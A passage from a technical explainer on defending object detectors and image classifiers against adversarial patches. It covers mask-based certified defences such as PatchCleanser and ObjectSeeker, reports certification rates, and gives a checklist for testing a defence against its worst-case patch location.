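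The patch's pattern also affects how well the defence works. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, AP for people with this defence was only 4.17 against AdvCloak patches. Retraining the segmentation network on a wider range of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, raised AP to 71.29. Another defence, PAD, sometimes mistook people for patches in real scenes and removed them. Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that located patches best was not the one that restored detection best, so a test should measure what the detector finds after the defence has run rather than how accurately the defence locates patches.

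### Proving a result for every location

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch in a stated set can cause a certain kind of failure. The set usually includes every pattern at every location in a given area, up to a maximum patch size. If the proof holds for an image, no location search within the set can find a failure of that kind.

Most of these proofs rely on masks. *MRCert* (2026) defines a covering mask set as one in which every allowed patch lies completely inside at least one mask. For the 80-pixel patch and 640-pixel image used earlier, a 5 by 5 grid of masks covers all 314,721 patch locations if each mask is 192 pixels wide and starts 113 pixels after the previous one.

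For classifiers, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) sets out the procedure of an earlier defence, PatchCleanser:

1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. If the label never changes, output it.
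3. If no mask passes step 2, output the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the tester checks that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. With 25 masks this takes 325 runs, counting each mask paired with itself.

The output is correct in every case because some mask hides the patch completely, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the clean one. Its label is therefore correct and stays correct under any second mask. A wrong label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the label under the mask that hides the patch differs from it and passes step 2.

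An image that fails the check may still be safe, because two masks may have hidden too much of it for the classifier to recognise. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* addresses this by masking every training image. The procedure stays the same, so the proof still holds. *CertVLA* (2026) uses covering masks for models that control robots.

#### ObjectSeeker's guarantees for detectors

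ObjectSeeker, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, adapts the masking argument to object detection. It needs no information about the patch's size, shape or location. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, one with each side masked, for 120 copies in total. The detector runs on the original image and on every copy. ObjectSeeker then adds the boxes found in the copies to the output, merging those that overlap. It leaves out a box from a copy only if one box from the original image covers more than 60% of it.

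An attacker cannot change what the detector finds in a copy that hides the whole patch. To certify an object, the tester goes through every allowed location and looks for a copy that hides the patch and still yields a good enough box b for the true box g:

(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside g) / area of g > T

Suppose a pedestrian's box covers 20,000 pixels, and a masked copy yields a 12,000-pixel box entirely inside it. The value is 7,200 / 20,000 = 0.36, so even if a box from the original image replaces this one, the replacement must cover at least 36% of the pedestrian. The main results use T = 0, so a box with the right class counts even if it covers only a small part of the object.

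The table shows the percentage of objects that Xiang and colleagues certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image. "Swin" is a two-stage detector with a transformer backbone.

| Detector and dataset | Far from the object | Close to the object | Over the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, Pascal VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
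| Swin, COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

At the confidence thresholds used, the detectors find 80% of objects in clean Pascal VOC images and 60% in COCO, which limits how many the defence could certify. When the patch is far from the object, some line always passes between them, so one copy shows the whole object. A close patch may leave no room for a line. If the patch lies over the object, every mask that hides the patch also hides part of the object. For example, a patch 60 pixels wide in the middle of a pedestrian 100 pixels wide leaves only a 20-pixel strip on either side, so the detector has to recognise the pedestrian from the part above or below the patch.

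These percentages are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new location for each object, but a single patch can only be in one place. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) uses this limit for classifiers that assign several labels to an image. In its example, a patch at the bottom left could hide a dog and a bicycle, but the patch would have to be near the top to hide the people. None of the three labels is safe against every patch location, but a single patch must leave at least one of them intact. The same reasoning could give detectors a better guarantee for crowded scenes.

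ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's AP on clean Pascal VOC images only from 94.3 to 92.9, but it needs 121 detector runs per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time per image to 40 milliseconds by using eight graphics cards and other optimisations. The guarantee covers attacks that hide objects but not attacks that create false ones, and it assumes a single patch. The team also tested two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, and reported 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches over it. They checked only about one in 2,500 pairs of locations, so these figures are estimates rather than proofs.

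Defences without proofs can do better against known attacks. With one patch on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69.16 for ObjectSeeker, a defence with a proof, compared with 86.57 for PAD and 87.42 for NutNet. However, those scores are weak evidence of how well the defences would handle locations and patterns that nobody has tried.

### Testing a defence at its own worst location

1. In the allowed set, include locations that the defence's training did not use, and report locations on, close to and far from the object separately.
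2. Attack the complete system, including any step that removes patches or merges boxes. Optimise a new pattern at about 20 random locations per image, then search outward from the most damaging ones.
3. Increase the steps and restarts until the results stop getting worse. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier trained at random locations, Rao and colleagues' random-location attack caused an error of 16.8% with 50 steps and 57.2% with 1,000.
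4. Run the same search separately on the undefended detector. Its worst location may be harmless once the defence is in place, so reusing it could make the defence look better than it is.
5. Add the plain-patch control and the baselines described earlier, and measure accuracy on clean images.
6. If the defence has a certificate, report the certified percentage beside the percentage that survived the attack, using the same objects, patch size and definition of a detection. If the tester certifies 18% of objects and the attack leaves 60% detected, the true worst-case figure lies between 18% and 60%.
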